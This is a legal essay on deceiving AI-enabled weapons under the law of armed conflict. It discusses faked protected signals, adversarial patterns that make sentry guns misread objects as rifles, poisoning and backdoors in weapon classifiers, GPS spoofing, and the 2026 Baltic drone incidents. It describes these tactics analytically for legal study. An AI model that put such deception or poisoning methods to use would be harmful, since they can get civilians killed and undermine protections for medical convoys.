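The law requires armies to respect signals of protection, but the more reliably a system respects them, the more an enemy gains by faking them. White, Kwik and Velenczei call this the *compliance paradox*. If a system holds fire for 99 out of 100 vehicles that send a valid medical code, an enemy with a valid code can expect nearly every false convoy to get through. The deployer could undermine this deception by making the system ignore half of all such codes, but half of the genuine medical convoys would then lose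 their protection.

People face the same problem with white flags, but software changes it. Boothby suggests that machines may be harder to exploit because they feel no fear or pity, even at the sight of wounded people. White, Kwik and Velenczei reply that consistency is the weakness, because an enemy can study and test a system that always applies the same rule until it finds a trick that works. The enemy can then copy the trick to a whole fleet of vehicles, whereas perfidy by people is limited by the number of soldiers willing to take part.

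An enemy can also exploit the rule on proportionality. Kwik describes an enemy who makes a system falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound, so that it calls off the strike because the expected harm seems excessive. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, since the trick puts no real civilians in danger. But the enemy still benefits from the deployer's care to spare civilians, and a deployer that has lost several targets this way will be tempted to discount civilians who really are on the roof.

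The best practical argument for the functional view is that if faking protected status to deceive a machine were lawful, armies would have good reason to make their systems give less weight to protected signals. Price likewise warns that armies might relax the standards in their software or stop using systems that distinguish civilians from fighters better than people do. Price proposes new rules on emblems in response, while White, Kwik and Velenczei rely on the existing rule on perfidy, so states would not need to negotiate a new text.

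Neither solution protects an army from an enemy willing to break the law, and a prosecution after the war does nothing for the soldiers the convoy killed. A deployer therefore still has to decide how much evidence its system should require before classifying a convoy as medical.

### What happens when a system looks for fakes

Suppose that an army's sensors pick up 1,000 protected signals during a campaign, of which 50 are fake. The army installs a detector that catches 80 per cent of the fakes but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine signals. These are invented figures. They give the following results, rounded to whole signals:

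| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake signals | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Genuine signals | 48 | 902 | 950 |
| All signals | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

The detector misses only 10 fakes, so about 1 per cent of the signals it passes are fake, compared with 5 per cent of all signals. But more than half of the signals it flags are genuine, because genuine signals outnumber fakes 19 to 1 overall. An army that attacked every flagged source would hit about 48 protected ones to stop 40 impostors.

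A flagged signal has only a 46 per cent chance of being fake, so the flag cannot by itself satisfy the duty under Article 57 to verify the target. Someone might still defend those attacks by weighing the harms. Striking a flagged convoy has the lower expected harm only if destroying a genuine medical convoy is less than 0.84 times as bad as letting a false one through. That comparison isn't absurd, because a false convoy might kill many soldiers.

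Forgery also puts genuine convoys at risk. If 200 of the 1,000 signals were fake, the same detector would flag 160 fakes and 40 genuine signals. Four out of five flagged signals would then be fake, so a commander would find it much easier to justify firing at them. The 40 genuine convoys would be in greater danger only because the enemy had sent more fakes.

An enemy that learned how the detector works would presumably design its fakes to get past it. If the detector caught only 20 per cent of fakes instead of 80, with 50 fakes as before, it would catch 10 and still flag 48 genuine signals, so more than four out of five flagged signals would be genuine. The army might not notice, because it could take the fewer alarms to mean that the enemy had stopped cheating.

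If a classifier is made harder to convince so that false medical codes don't fool it, it will also reject more genuine codes. The deployer misses fewer disguised enemy forces (false negatives) but attacks more of the people whom the law protects most strongly (false positives). Hardening a classifier against other tricks, such as dummy tanks, is different because it saves missiles and may save civilians as well.

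The army can avoid much of this harm by checking flagged signals before it fires. If two detectors have the same error rates but make unrelated mistakes, running the second on only the flagged signals would flag 32 of the 40 fakes again but only 2 or 3 of the 48 genuine ones. A drone could also take a closer look, or an officer could call the organisation that supposedly sent the convoy.

The army can also protect itself without attacking. It can move its soldiers to cover, track the convoy with other sensors, or order it to stop at a checkpoint well away from the defenders. Given the evidence it had, the system in the scenario was right to withhold fire, but the defenders were unprepared when the drones came. Failing to prepare them was a military mistake, but it did not breach Article 57, which protects civilians and not the deployer's own troops. It also does not excuse the people who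 sent the convoy.

*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target depends on the available means, so cryptographic proof of a message's origin changes what is feasible. If genuine medical convoys carried such proof, an army that fired on one without quickly checking it would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible to verify its target.

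## Patterned handbags in a market: when fooling a weapon counts as an attack

A deceiver can make a weapon hold its fire, as the false medical convoy did, or make it fire at people it would otherwise have left alone. Kwik gives the example of an army that makes its enemy's autonomous weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that the weapon fires at shoppers instead of the army's soldiers.

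A longer version appears in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik. In this invented scenario, an occupying army guards a small town with AI-controlled sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for an enemy soldier. One day they gun down dozens of people coming home from the market. All the victims were holding turtle figurines that a vendor had handed out that morning. The army withdraws the guns and discovers weeks later that its enemy had printed the figurines with a pattern that made the guns classify them as rifles. The figurine is modelled on the real 3D-printed turtle.

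### Why it matters who the attacker is

The deployer's gun fired the shots, but the deceiver caused it to target those people. Who counts as the attacker matters because most of the detailed duties in Article 57, including the proportionality calculation, apply only to attacks. In any other military operation, a party owes civilians constant care, but it does not have to weigh their expected deaths against the military advantage.

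Suppose a deceiver wants to get 20 soldiers across a street covered by a sentry gun, and hands out 50 patterned bags in the market next to it. If handing out the bags is an attack, the deceiver may not direct it at the shoppers and must consider how many of them it is likely to kill. If it is only a countermeasure, the deceiver has no duty to make that calculation. The deployer can't make that calculation because it doesn't know about the bags. Kwik worries that each side will call the other the attacker, and that civilians will suffer as a result.

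Older examples of deception are a poor guide to cases where an enemy fools an AI classifier. If a tank crew obeyed a radio message telling them to attack friendly forces, Kwik thinks we would blame the crew for their stupidity, even if their shell also killed several shoppers. But the crew could have questioned such a strange order, whereas operators get no similar warning when a gun misreads a handbag.

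The extreme cases are easier. A smokescreen that spoils the aim of a laser-guided bomb is lawful, and whoever dropped the bomb is still the attacker. A hacker who takes over an enemy drone and shoots civilians with it is the attacker. The patterned bag falls between these cases because the deceiver strongly influences what the gun shoots without taking it over.

### The Oslo Manual on control and intent

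An international group of experts published the Oslo Manual in 2020. It is not binding law, but its Rule 45 addresses a closely related problem. Under that rule, someone who seizes control of a weapon system becomes responsible for its use "in accordance with the degree and the duration of the control exercised". A hacker with full control must therefore obey all the rules on attacks.

The manual's commentary also covers a hacker who interferes with the weapon without taking it over:

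- A hacker who knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon fire at a target, or a category of targets, of the hacker's own choice is responsible for the consequences.
- So is a hacker who intends the weapon to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately.
- If the interference only foreseeably makes the enemy's attacks indiscriminate, it may breach the duties of constant care and of protecting one's own civilians. As Kwik reads this passage, the deployer is still the attacker.

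According to the manual, it may be impossible to hold either side responsible if a weapon crashes while the two sides are fighting over control of it.

The second and third situations can lead to the same deaths and differ only in whether the hacker wanted indiscriminate fire or could merely foresee it. Kwik finds this a slightly odd way to decide who has an attacker's duties, because it is how criminal lawyers reason about guilt.

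The experts wrote the rule for hackers, but fooling a weapon with a patterned handbag requires no hacking. Extending the rule to patterns also makes its first situation hard to apply. A deceiver who puts a rifle pattern on handbags has arguably chosen the people carrying them as a category of targets, even if the only aim is to protect some soldiers. But an army that sets up a dummy tank also chooses what its enemy will shoot at, and the Protocol lists decoys as lawful ruses. So either "choice" must mean more than offering a false target, or the rule must cover only interference with the weapon's own controls.

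### Boothby's parry

In *Highly Automated and Autonomous Technologies* (2018), Boothby, a retired deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, leaves more of the responsibility with the deployer. In a passage that Kwik quotes, he uses "parry" for an act that redirects violence "away from its intended object". The party that parries does not become the attacker, because it is not taking over the munition "with a view to using it as his weapon". If it can decide what the weapon will hit, or what kind of thing it will hit, it is no longer parrying.

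This makes sense for a missile in flight, which one side has already launched and the other is trying to push off course to survive. It is harder to apply to a sentry gun. If the gun was about to fire at soldiers crossing the street and the bags draw its fire, the deceiver has redirected that fire. But if the gun would not otherwise have fired, there was nothing to redirect, and the bags caused the shooting. With enough ammunition, the gun may shoot both the soldiers and the shoppers.

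### Kwik's test of foreseeable harm

Kwik starts from the law on cyber operations. Computer code is not violent in itself, so lawyers look at its effects. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, published a legal analysis of redirected missiles called *Scenario 27*. According to that analysis, it is widely accepted that a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or damage objects. Kwik applies the same test to a patterned handbag, which is also not violent in itself.

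The result depends on what the deceiver is trying to do. Kwik distinguishes five strategies:

- *Military false positive*: the deceiver makes the weapon fire on the deployer's own forces. This is an attack by the deceiver.
- *Civilian false positive*: the deceiver wants the weapon to hit civilians. This is also an attack by the deceiver, and an unlawful one.
- *Agnostic false positive*: the deceiver wants the weapon to waste its fire and does not care what it hits. This is an attack if the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm.
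- *False negative*: the deceiver makes the weapon ignore real targets. This is usually not an attack.
- *Random drop*: the deceiver wants the weapon to make more errors of any kind, perhaps so that the deployer loses faith in it and withdraws it. This is an attack only if the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm.

The first strategy can be lawful, because the deployer's tanks are legitimate targets. But the deceiver then has all the duties of an attacker, so it must verify that whatever the weapon will misclassify is military, and should wait until few civilians are nearby. Kwik thinks this strategy probably needs a backdoor, since a deployer would soon notice a weapon that kept firing at its own side.

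The turtle story is a civilian false positive. The deceiver violated the ban on attacking civilians and may have committed a war crime. Its motive was still military, because the public outrage forced the occupier to withdraw every gun. An army with a 3D printer and a few good engineers could this way neutralise weapons it could never afford to build.

Some lawyers would call causing a false negative an attack if it damaged the enemy's military capacity enough. Kwik thinks the label would make little practical difference, because a weapon that doesn't fire endangers few civilians. That is true of a sentry gun but less so of a missile, which still comes down somewhere if it fails to recognise a bomber covered in tyres.

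Random drop depends heavily on the setting. Suppose a weapon protects convoys from ambush by shooting at people it classifies as insurgents. A trick that makes it unreliable in towns will foreseeably get civilians killed, though the deceiver cannot predict which ones.

Kwik departs from the Oslo Manual mainly on the agnostic false positive. Under the manual, a deceiver who foresees indiscriminate fire but does not intend it does not become the attacker, whereas under Kwik's test foreseeing it is enough. Kwik argues that even a careful deployer often cannot detect a pattern before the weapon reacts to it, so if only the deployer had an attacker's duties, nobody able to perform them would be obliged to.

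### Four versions of the trick

The table shows whom each account treats as the attacker. It assumes that the deployer controls the town.

| What the deceiver does | Oslo Manual | Parry | Foreseeable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands out patterned bags to get civilians shot | Deceiver | Deceiver | Deceiver |
| Leaves patterned bags in an empty field to waste shots | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
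| Hands out patterned bags in a crowded market to waste shots | Deployer, unless marking the bags counts as choosing a target | Deployer, unless marking the bags counts as choosing a target | Deceiver |
| Poisons the training data months earlier so that the weapon fires too readily | Deployer | Deployer | Probably the deployer |

Luring enemy fire into an empty field cannot count as an attack by the deceiver, or every dummy tank would be an attack by the army that built it. Such attacks would often be unlawful too, because the law counts anything that is not a military objective as a civilian object. CCDCOE considers a state that discovers its missile in flight is heading for a family home and steers it into an empty parking lot. On a strict reading, that state has attacked a civilian object. So would an army that lured shots into a field, if the law treated it as the attacker.

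The accounts disagree about the crowded market, where the deceiver wants the same thing as in the field but knows that people are in the way. The other two accounts still protect the shoppers, because even a deceiver who is not the attacker must take constant care. Kwik agrees that this duty rules out a trick that will obviously send a weapon on a rampage in a crowded street. The choice of account matters most in less obvious cases, such as a side street where three or four people might be walking. An attacker must estimate the risk to them and compare it with the expected advantage, whereas the duty of constant care does not require this.

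Poisoning is less likely to count as an attack. Kwik imagines a deceiver who makes a system more likely to fire. The deployer will not use the system for another month and has not decided where to use it. The deceiver cannot weigh civilian harm in strikes that nobody has planned, and the deployer has time to test the system. A delay alone does not rule out an attack. Someone who hides a bomb with a 30-day timer under a market stall has launched an attack, because they know where it will explode.

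A poisoner may still know a good deal about the overall harm. In the earlier example of a road with 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles, a classifier with a 2 per cent false-positive rate wrongly flags about 20 vehicles. If poisoning raised the rate to 5 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 50. A poisoner who expects the enemy to use the system on a hundred such roads can be fairly sure that civilians will die, unless operators catch nearly all the extra errors. Kwik is right that the poisoner cannot make a proportionality calculation for any particular strike, but it is odd to call the deaths unforeseeable.

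The answer changes if the poisoner has planted a backdoor. Kwik considers backdoors the deceptions most likely to count as attacks, because the deceiver controls when and where the error happens. A person about to display the trigger in a market can see who is standing there.

### When the deceiver endangers its own civilians

Article 49 defines an attack as violence "against the adversary", and CCDCOE follows this wording closely. In one of its examples, a state hacks an incoming missile and sends it back into a civilian neighbourhood of the state that launched it, which is a new and unlawful attack. Van Benthem (2021), in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces*, also treats sending a missile back at the enemy as an attack.

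In another example, a missile is heading by mistake for a neighbourhood in the defending state. The defenders think it will hit a military target and steer it towards the same neighbourhood so that they can accuse the enemy of a war crime. CCDCOE concludes that the defenders have not carried out an attack, because the people they endangered were under their own control. However, they have violated those people's right to life under human rights law.

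On this reading, whether handing out the patterned bags is an attack depends on which side controls the market. In the turtle story the occupier controls the town, so the deceiver's act is directed against the adversary. If the market were behind the deceiver's own lines, handing out the bags would not be an attack, even if the deceiver wanted the shoppers dead. Kwik's framework does not draw this distinction. It matters because an army that wants its enemy to commit an atrocity on camera will often find its own civilians the easiest to reach.

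Using the bags would still be unlawful there, because the deceiver would breach the duty of constant care and the Article 58 duty to protect its own civilians, and would violate their right to life. But without an attack, it would be hard to charge the deceiver with the war crime of attacking civilians.

### The false reports about the V-weapons

Kwik's historical example of an agnostic false positive comes from the Second World War, when Britain sent Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes that the British wanted to protect military targets and did not want to destroy homes.

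*London under attack* (Burri, 2016) gives the full history, which is less simple. In June 1944 Germany began firing V-weapons, early guided missiles, at London. The missiles were inaccurate, and German engineers relied on spies in London to report where they landed. Many of those spies had become British double agents. The British believed the Germans were aiming at Charing Cross, a busy railway station in central London. About ten days into the bombing, the average point of impact was roughly four miles south-east of the station, in Dulwich.

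Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the committee organising Britain's home defence, proposed that the agents report selected impacts so that the missiles seemed to be flying too far. The Germans would then shorten the range, and the average point of impact would move about six miles further south-east. Officials estimated that this would save 1,600 lives a month compared with convincing the Germans that the missiles were on target, and 2,200 compared with giving them an accurate picture.

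The difference between those figures implies that accurate reports would have led to about 600 more deaths a month than pretending the missiles were on target. Any report the agents sent would affect who died.

The military chiefs supported the plan, but the ministers in the War Cabinet rejected it because they did not think the government should authorise something that would bring heavier bombing to parts of south London. They asked instead for reports that would confuse the Germans, an approach closer to a random drop. In *Why moral theorizing needs real cases* (2020), Burri points out that confusion also endangered some people who might otherwise have been safe, and only made it harder to predict who they would be. Burri argues that the ministers had a real moral reason for their reluctance, because redirection showed unequal concern for different parts of the population, but thinks redirection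 could still have been part of the best response.

Modern law did not exist in 1944, but the case is a useful test of the three accounts. The parry account gives the natural answer that Germany would have been the attacker wherever the missiles landed, because it was firing them at a city. Britain might be responsible under the Oslo Manual, since Findlater Stewart had picked the area where the missiles should fall. If foreseeability alone were the test, Britain would also have been an attacker, because the deaths in south London were foreseeable.

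That would be a bad result, because an attacker may weigh civilian deaths only against a military advantage, and CCDCOE notes that preventing civilian casualties is not a military objective in itself. If the plan had been an attack, the 1,600 lives it was expected to save each month would not have counted in its favour. The words "against the adversary" keep the plan from counting as an attack, because the people at risk were Britain's own. Article 58 would then require Britain to have done what was feasible to protect the civilians under its control, and saving many more than it endangered would be a strong argument that it had.

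Foreseeability also does not capture the fact that Germany was already bombarding London, and that the plan would have redirected later V-weapons towards places where they were expected to kill fewer people. The patterned bags endangered people the gun would not otherwise have targeted.

### Imaginary civilians

A deceiver can also make a weapon detect civilians who do not exist, like those on the roof of the military compound in Kwik's earlier example. Because the weapon does not fire, this is a false negative and not an attack under Kwik's framework. Whether it is human shielding is harder to answer.

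Article 51(7) forbids a party to use the presence or movements of civilians to protect military objectives, but nobody is on the roof. Kwik compares the trick to a rumour that dozens of civilians live in empty rooms beside an arms depot. An enemy naive enough to believe it without checking will leave the depot alone, but the rumour puts nobody in the line of fire. Kwik leaves open whether the trick breaches the ban, since it exploits the enemy's duty to avoid excessive harm, as real shields would. The ban seems to cover only the use of real civilians, because it exists mainly to stop armies from exposing civilians to attack.

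The weapon spares the compound only because the law protects civilians, so the trick still abuses legal protection and is not a lawful ruse. But nobody dies as a direct result, so it is not perfidy either. The argument for perfidy would be much stronger if the weapon misclassified real soldiers on the roof as civilians and the soldiers then opened fire.

Article 50 requires a deployer to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian, but it does not cover a deployer that suspects such a trick and doubts that the person exists. That doubt falls under the general duty to verify, so the deployer should check again with a different sensor before it ignores anyone. Once it has good evidence that the figures are false, it can leave them out of its calculation, but it must still count any real civilians in the compound.

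### Boothby's 2026 remarks

Boothby returned to the subject in August 2026, in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* There is a strong argument that a defender who takes complete control of an enemy weapon and uses it to harm the enemy has become the attacker. A defender who deflects the weapon without directing it at another target probably has not. Boothby expects that in many cases between these two it will be hard to tell attacker from victim, and he hopes a new research project by Kwik will bring some clarity.

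These remarks are brief and openly preliminary, and they do not reject foreseeability. But Boothby excludes deflection because it is not a violent act, and that reason does not depend on what the defender foresees. A defender who knocks a missile off course above a city can usually foresee that it will land on someone. If that made the defender an attacker, they would have to weigh the likely deaths within a few seconds or let the missile hit its target, a choice that Boothby's view avoids.

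The maker of the patterned bags has days to think about the consequences before anyone fires. Foreseeability is therefore a better test for tricks that cause a weapon to open fire than for tricks that divert one already in flight. Kwik's framework would be more convincing if it treated the two kinds of trick differently.

Boothby also asks what happens if an AI-controlled defence interferes with an AI-controlled weapon and causes it to attack civilians. The attack may have happened without anyone foreseeing it. Kwik's Lieber Institute essay raises a similar problem with swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other. An enemy might insert a false member that sends misleading messages to the rest. Because the swarm's behaviour emerges from many small interactions, perhaps neither side could predict the result. Kwik accepts that such a case strains the framework.

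It is also unsettled how likely the harm must be and whose foresight counts. A test of what the deceiver actually foresaw would reward a deceiver who avoided finding out. Kwik's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" suggests an objective standard, which would solve this, but Kwik also calls the deceiver's mental state the dominant condition. CCDCOE notes that there has been little discussion of the limits of foreseeability.

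Proof is also difficult, and Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technique. A backdoor gives its user so much control that they almost certainly wanted the result. With other tricks, the evidence may disappear quickly, because a deceiver can remove a pattern as soon as it has worked. Probably only the deployer can examine its system, so Kwik urges deployers to keep proper records.

### What the deployer still owes

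Kwik holds that if the deceiver is the attacker, the deployer must still take constant care and protect the civilians under its control. It must monitor its weapons, intervene if they start to endanger civilians unexpectedly, and make them reasonably resistant to deception. These duties cover only deceptions that the deployer could foresee and identify. If the deployer is the attacker, it has all the duties in Article 57, even if the deceiver has broken the law.

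Kwik writes of responsibility transferring from one party to the other, but the law does not seem to require that only one of them be the attacker. When a defender sends a missile back at the state that launched it, CCDCOE treats both the launch and the redirection as attacks. In the market, the deceiver could likewise be attacking by handing out the bags, and the deployer by letting its gun fire at people it misclassifies as enemy fighters.

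This would add little to a careful deployer's duties, since Article 57 requires only feasible precautions and the deployer may have had no feasible way to detect the pattern. But a careless deployer could not escape an attacker's duties by blaming the deceiver. According to CCDCOE, there are hints in some legal writing and state practice that an attacker breaches the duty of precaution only if its carelessness leads to harm. A deployer that left a gun unsupervised over a market street would usually meet that condition too, because someone watching might have stopped the gun.

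Perhaps nobody could have prevented the first shots in the turtle story. But dozens of people died, and anyone watching the guns' cameras would soon have seen villagers falling with figurines in their hands. From that moment, Article 57 required the deployer to stop firing.

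## Ukrainian drones diverted into Latvia and Estonia in 2026

The sentry gun and the patterned handbags are invented examples, but armies interfere with each other's weapons in flight every day. In 2026 several drones that Ukraine had launched at Russia came down in neighbouring countries that were at war with neither side. Ukraine blames Russian electronic warfare, which uses radio signals to disrupt enemy equipment. The strikes on Latvia and Estonia injured nobody, but they damaged property and led international lawyers to ask who is responsible for a weapon that one state launched and another diverted.

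### The strikes in March and May

At 3:43 a.m. on 25 March 2026, a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in north-eastern Estonia and exploded, but the power supply continued. According to ERR News' *EDF commander*, several drones had crossed from Russia that morning during a Ukrainian attack on Ust-Luga, a Russian port less than 50 kilometres from the power station. Another drone crashed in Latvia the same night, and Latvia's military identified it as Ukrainian from the debris (Latvian National Armed Forces, *A drone that crashed in Latvia has been identified*, 2026).

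On 7 May three more drones flew into Latvia from Russia. One exploded at an oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border, damaging four empty tanks and starting a small fire. Another crashed in a field, and the third flew out again. *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, by the international lawyers Schmitt and Klonowska in Just Security, gives this count of the drones.

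Latvian officials said they had not shot the drones down because they could not guarantee the safety of people and buildings below. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said that the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, had lost her trust, and he resigned on 10 May (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Siliņa's coalition then collapsed and she resigned too.

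On 10 May, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said investigations had proved that Russian electronic warfare was "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". Ukraine had earlier apologised to Finland for two drones that crashed there and, according to DW, said Russian interference was the most likely cause.

Russia responded by accusing the Baltic states of helping Ukraine. Hours after the Rēzekne strike, its Defence Ministry accused Ukraine of attacking civilian sites in St Petersburg through Latvian airspace, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). The Russian foreign ministry had already threatened the Baltic governments after the March strikes (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russia threatens Baltic states with ‘consequences’*, 2026).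 The three Baltic foreign ministers replied jointly on 10 April that they had never allowed anyone to use their territory or airspace for drone attacks on Russia (quoted in DFRLab, *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South*, 2026). Russia kept up the threats, and on 20 May a Kremlin spokesman said the military was working on a response.

### How spoofing and jamming work

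Long-range drones commonly navigate by satellite. Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and a receiver works out its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. The receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every measurement:

measured distance = true distance + *c* · *b*

Here *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the clock error. The receiver has to find four unknowns, its three coordinates and *b*, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. The timing must be precise, because an error of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

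*Jamming* drowns these signals in radio noise. This is fairly easy because the signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and arrive very weak. A jammed receiver reports no position. The drone may crash, or it may switch to inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own measured turns and accelerations. The estimate's errors grow with time. In the crudest case, where a drone just holds its heading and airspeed, a crosswind of 30 kilometres an hour pushes it 15 kilometres off course in half an hour.

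*Spoofing* replaces the signals with imitations whose timing is slightly wrong, so that the receiver calculates a false position. The autopilot then corrects an error that does not exist, which moves the drone off course by the same distance in the opposite direction. If the receiver reports a point 5 kilometres east of the drone's true position, the autopilot will fly it 5 kilometres too far west. Making a drone aimed at Ust-Luga hit Auvere would require building up a false offset of nearly 50 kilometres in the direction away from Auvere, without the drone's other instruments revealing the error.

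A spoofer who knows a drone's route can choose roughly where it goes, while a jammer can only stop it from navigating properly. Jamming isn't deception, because it removes information without supplying false information. Spoofing is deception, but it involves no false claim to legal protection, so using it against an enemy drone is a ruse and not perfidy.

### A false position and a misread image

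A drone with a false position may strike the wrong building without misreading any image, because it flies to a set of coordinates and detonates without having to tell an oil tank from a school. Training a classifier to resist adversarial examples would not prevent this error. A camera that compared the ground with a stored map might prevent it, because the enemy would then have to fool two very different instruments.

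The Rēzekne strike may have involved both kinds of error. European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) reports a Latvian suggestion, as one of several possible explanations, that the drones carried an AI component and flew into the tanks because the tanks look like targets in Russia. Schmitt and Klonowska describe how this could happen. Jamming cuts the drone off from satellite navigation and its operator, the onboard AI takes over and searches for its target, and it finds a Latvian oil depot that resembles a Russian one.

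If that is right, the classifier made a false positive error, though nobody had designed anything to fool it. It would have been correct to recognise the tanks as oil tanks but wrong to treat them as Russian, since an image of a tank can hardly show that. Nobody has confirmed that the drones carried such software.

### What the evidence supports

Höller considers Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia redirects drones into the Baltic states on purpose. But the quoted words are narrower. Every defender who jams a drone deliberately diverts it from its target, and much of the law depends on the separate question of whether Russia also meant the drones to reach Latvia. Ukraine also has an obvious interest in blaming Russia for damage that its own drones caused.

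The places the drones hit are some evidence that the targets were chosen. A lost drone would usually come down in a field or a forest. Oil depots and power stations cover very little land, yet drones struck one of each about six weeks apart. The drones could still have hit these sites by chance, since Ukraine was sending waves of them past these borders and a low-flying drone can easily hit a tall chimney. Onboard AI would explain the strike on the oil tanks without any Russian plan, but it explains the chimney strike less well.

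The fullest official finding so far points to accident, at least further north. In September, Finnish police and border guards reported on four Ukrainian drones that came down in Finland in March and April, all carrying explosives. They concluded that strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland and the weather had thrown the drones off course, and that nobody had aimed them at Finland (Lehto, 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). This makes an accident at Auvere, near the same gulf, more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence about Rēzekne, hundreds of kilometres further south.

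Estonian prosecutors closed the Auvere case in October. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that they found no reason to think anyone had deliberately attacked Estonia, but that too little of the drone survived the explosion to establish its origin. Investigators had asked Ukrainian experts whether it could be a stray Ukrainian drone and still could not tell. Although this remains unproven, it probably was one, given the attack on Ust-Luga that night.

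A Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes heavy Russian spoofing and jamming at the time. On 14 August allied fighters shot down a Ukrainian drone over Latvia that had come in from Belarus, most likely because of Russian electronic warfare, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Balvu novadā notriektais drons bija Ukrainas bezpilota lidaparāts*. EconoTimes' *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (2026) reports that in early November Latvia judged that one new drone was probably Ukrainian and that another, which flew back into Russia, was probably Russian.

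These findings neither show nor rule out that Russia steered a drone to a chosen place in Latvia or Estonia. Schmitt and Klonowska wrote before most of these findings, but their conclusion that the facts did not allow a confident answer still seems right.

### What Russia is responsible for

Russia may have steered the drones into the Baltic states on purpose, or they may have strayed there because Russia was defending itself. The difference matters more for some rules than for others, and the table gives Schmitt and Klonowska's conclusions about Russia in each case.

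| Rule | Deliberate | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for another state's sovereignty | Breach | Breach |
| Ban on the use of force | Breach where the drones did damage, and arguably elsewhere | No breach, unless Russia consciously disregarded the risk |
| Respect for neutral territory | Breach | Breach, because the harm was foreseeable |
| Start of an armed conflict with the state hit | Yes, if Russia meant to cause harm and did | No |

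A state is responsible for conduct that is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct here is easy to attribute to Russia because the people running the transmitters almost certainly belonged to its armed forces. It doesn't matter that the drones were Ukrainian. Whether the state meant to do wrong matters only if the particular rule makes intent part of the breach.

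Every state has exclusive control over its own airspace, and Schmitt and Klonowska hold that Russia violated Latvian and Estonian sovereignty if its interference contributed materially to the drones' entry. On their reading, Russia could not escape responsibility by showing that onboard AI made the drones behave unforeseeably, because the rule on sovereignty does not require foreseeability.

The ban on the use of force is harder to apply. The United Nations Charter forbids force "against" another state's territorial integrity or political independence, and Schmitt and Klonowska take the word "against" to require some purpose. States have generally not treated stray munitions and navigational errors as force against the country where they landed. But Schmitt and Klonowska think it reasonable to treat "against" as satisfied when a state knew, or should have known, that its jamming was likely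 to send armed drones into a neighbour, and took no precautions and gave no warning.

Neutral states have a right to stay out of other people's wars, and warring states have a right to fight effectively. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* concludes that unforeseeable spillover into neutral territory breaks no rule, and that foreseeable spillover requires balancing these two rights. Schmitt and Klonowska call the Baltic incidents a close case. Protecting ports and refineries is important to Russia, and they ask whether it had other ways to do so. They side with the neutral states, partly because the March strikes should have alerted Russian operators to the danger before May. By the same reasoning, each new drone diverted into neutral territory has weakened Russia's position.

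Russia would struggle to find a legal excuse. International law excuses a state when an irresistible or unforeseen event prevents it from meeting an obligation, but not if its own conduct helped cause the event. It sometimes excuses a breach that was the only way to avert a grave danger, but not if the state contributed to the danger. Russia did contribute, because Ukraine was attacking Russian ports in response to Russia's invasion. Russia cannot plead self-defence either, since there is no right of self-defence against a state that is lawfully defending itself.

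A breach of sovereignty alone would entitle Latvia to demand reparation from Russia. Latvia could also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts short of force, to make Russia stop the breach and make reparation.

### Whether a state can use force by accident

On 29 May a drone hit an apartment building in Galați, Romania, and injured two people. Romania's president identified it as a Russian Geran-2 and suggested Ukrainian air defences had hit it and changed its course. Russia's president suggested it might be Ukrainian. If the Romanian account is right, the roles were the reverse of those at Rēzekne, because Russia launched the drone and Ukraine's defences sent it into a third country.

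Van Benthem and Schmitt discuss the incident in Just Security's *Drones Over Europe* and ask whether a state breaks the ban on force if it harms another state without meaning to. Scholars disagree. Marko Milanovic and Russell Buchan see strong reasons to think that only the act and its effects count. Christian Henderson considers intent essential. Erin Pobjie distinguishes the act from its result. She reads the Charter as requiring that the state meant to act, but as leaving open whether it must also have meant the harm.

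Van Benthem and Schmitt lean towards requiring intent. They cite the word "against" and a case between Iran and the United States, in which the International Court of Justice considered whether a missile and some mines had been aimed specifically at American ships. They add that the Charter's drafters were trying to prevent deliberate wars like the one that had just ended. None of this is decisive, because the court was discussing "armed attack", a narrower term than "force".

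Governments' reactions to such accidents also suggest, though weakly, that intent matters. No state had accused Russia of using force against Romania when van Benthem and Schmitt wrote. After a Ukrainian air defence missile came down in Poland in 2022, NATO's secretary-general said that this was not Ukraine's fault and blamed Russia's attacks. Latvia saw no reason to invoke even NATO's consultation clause over the stray drones. But a government may keep quiet about a breach to avoid a wider war, so silence is poor evidence of what it thinks the law is.

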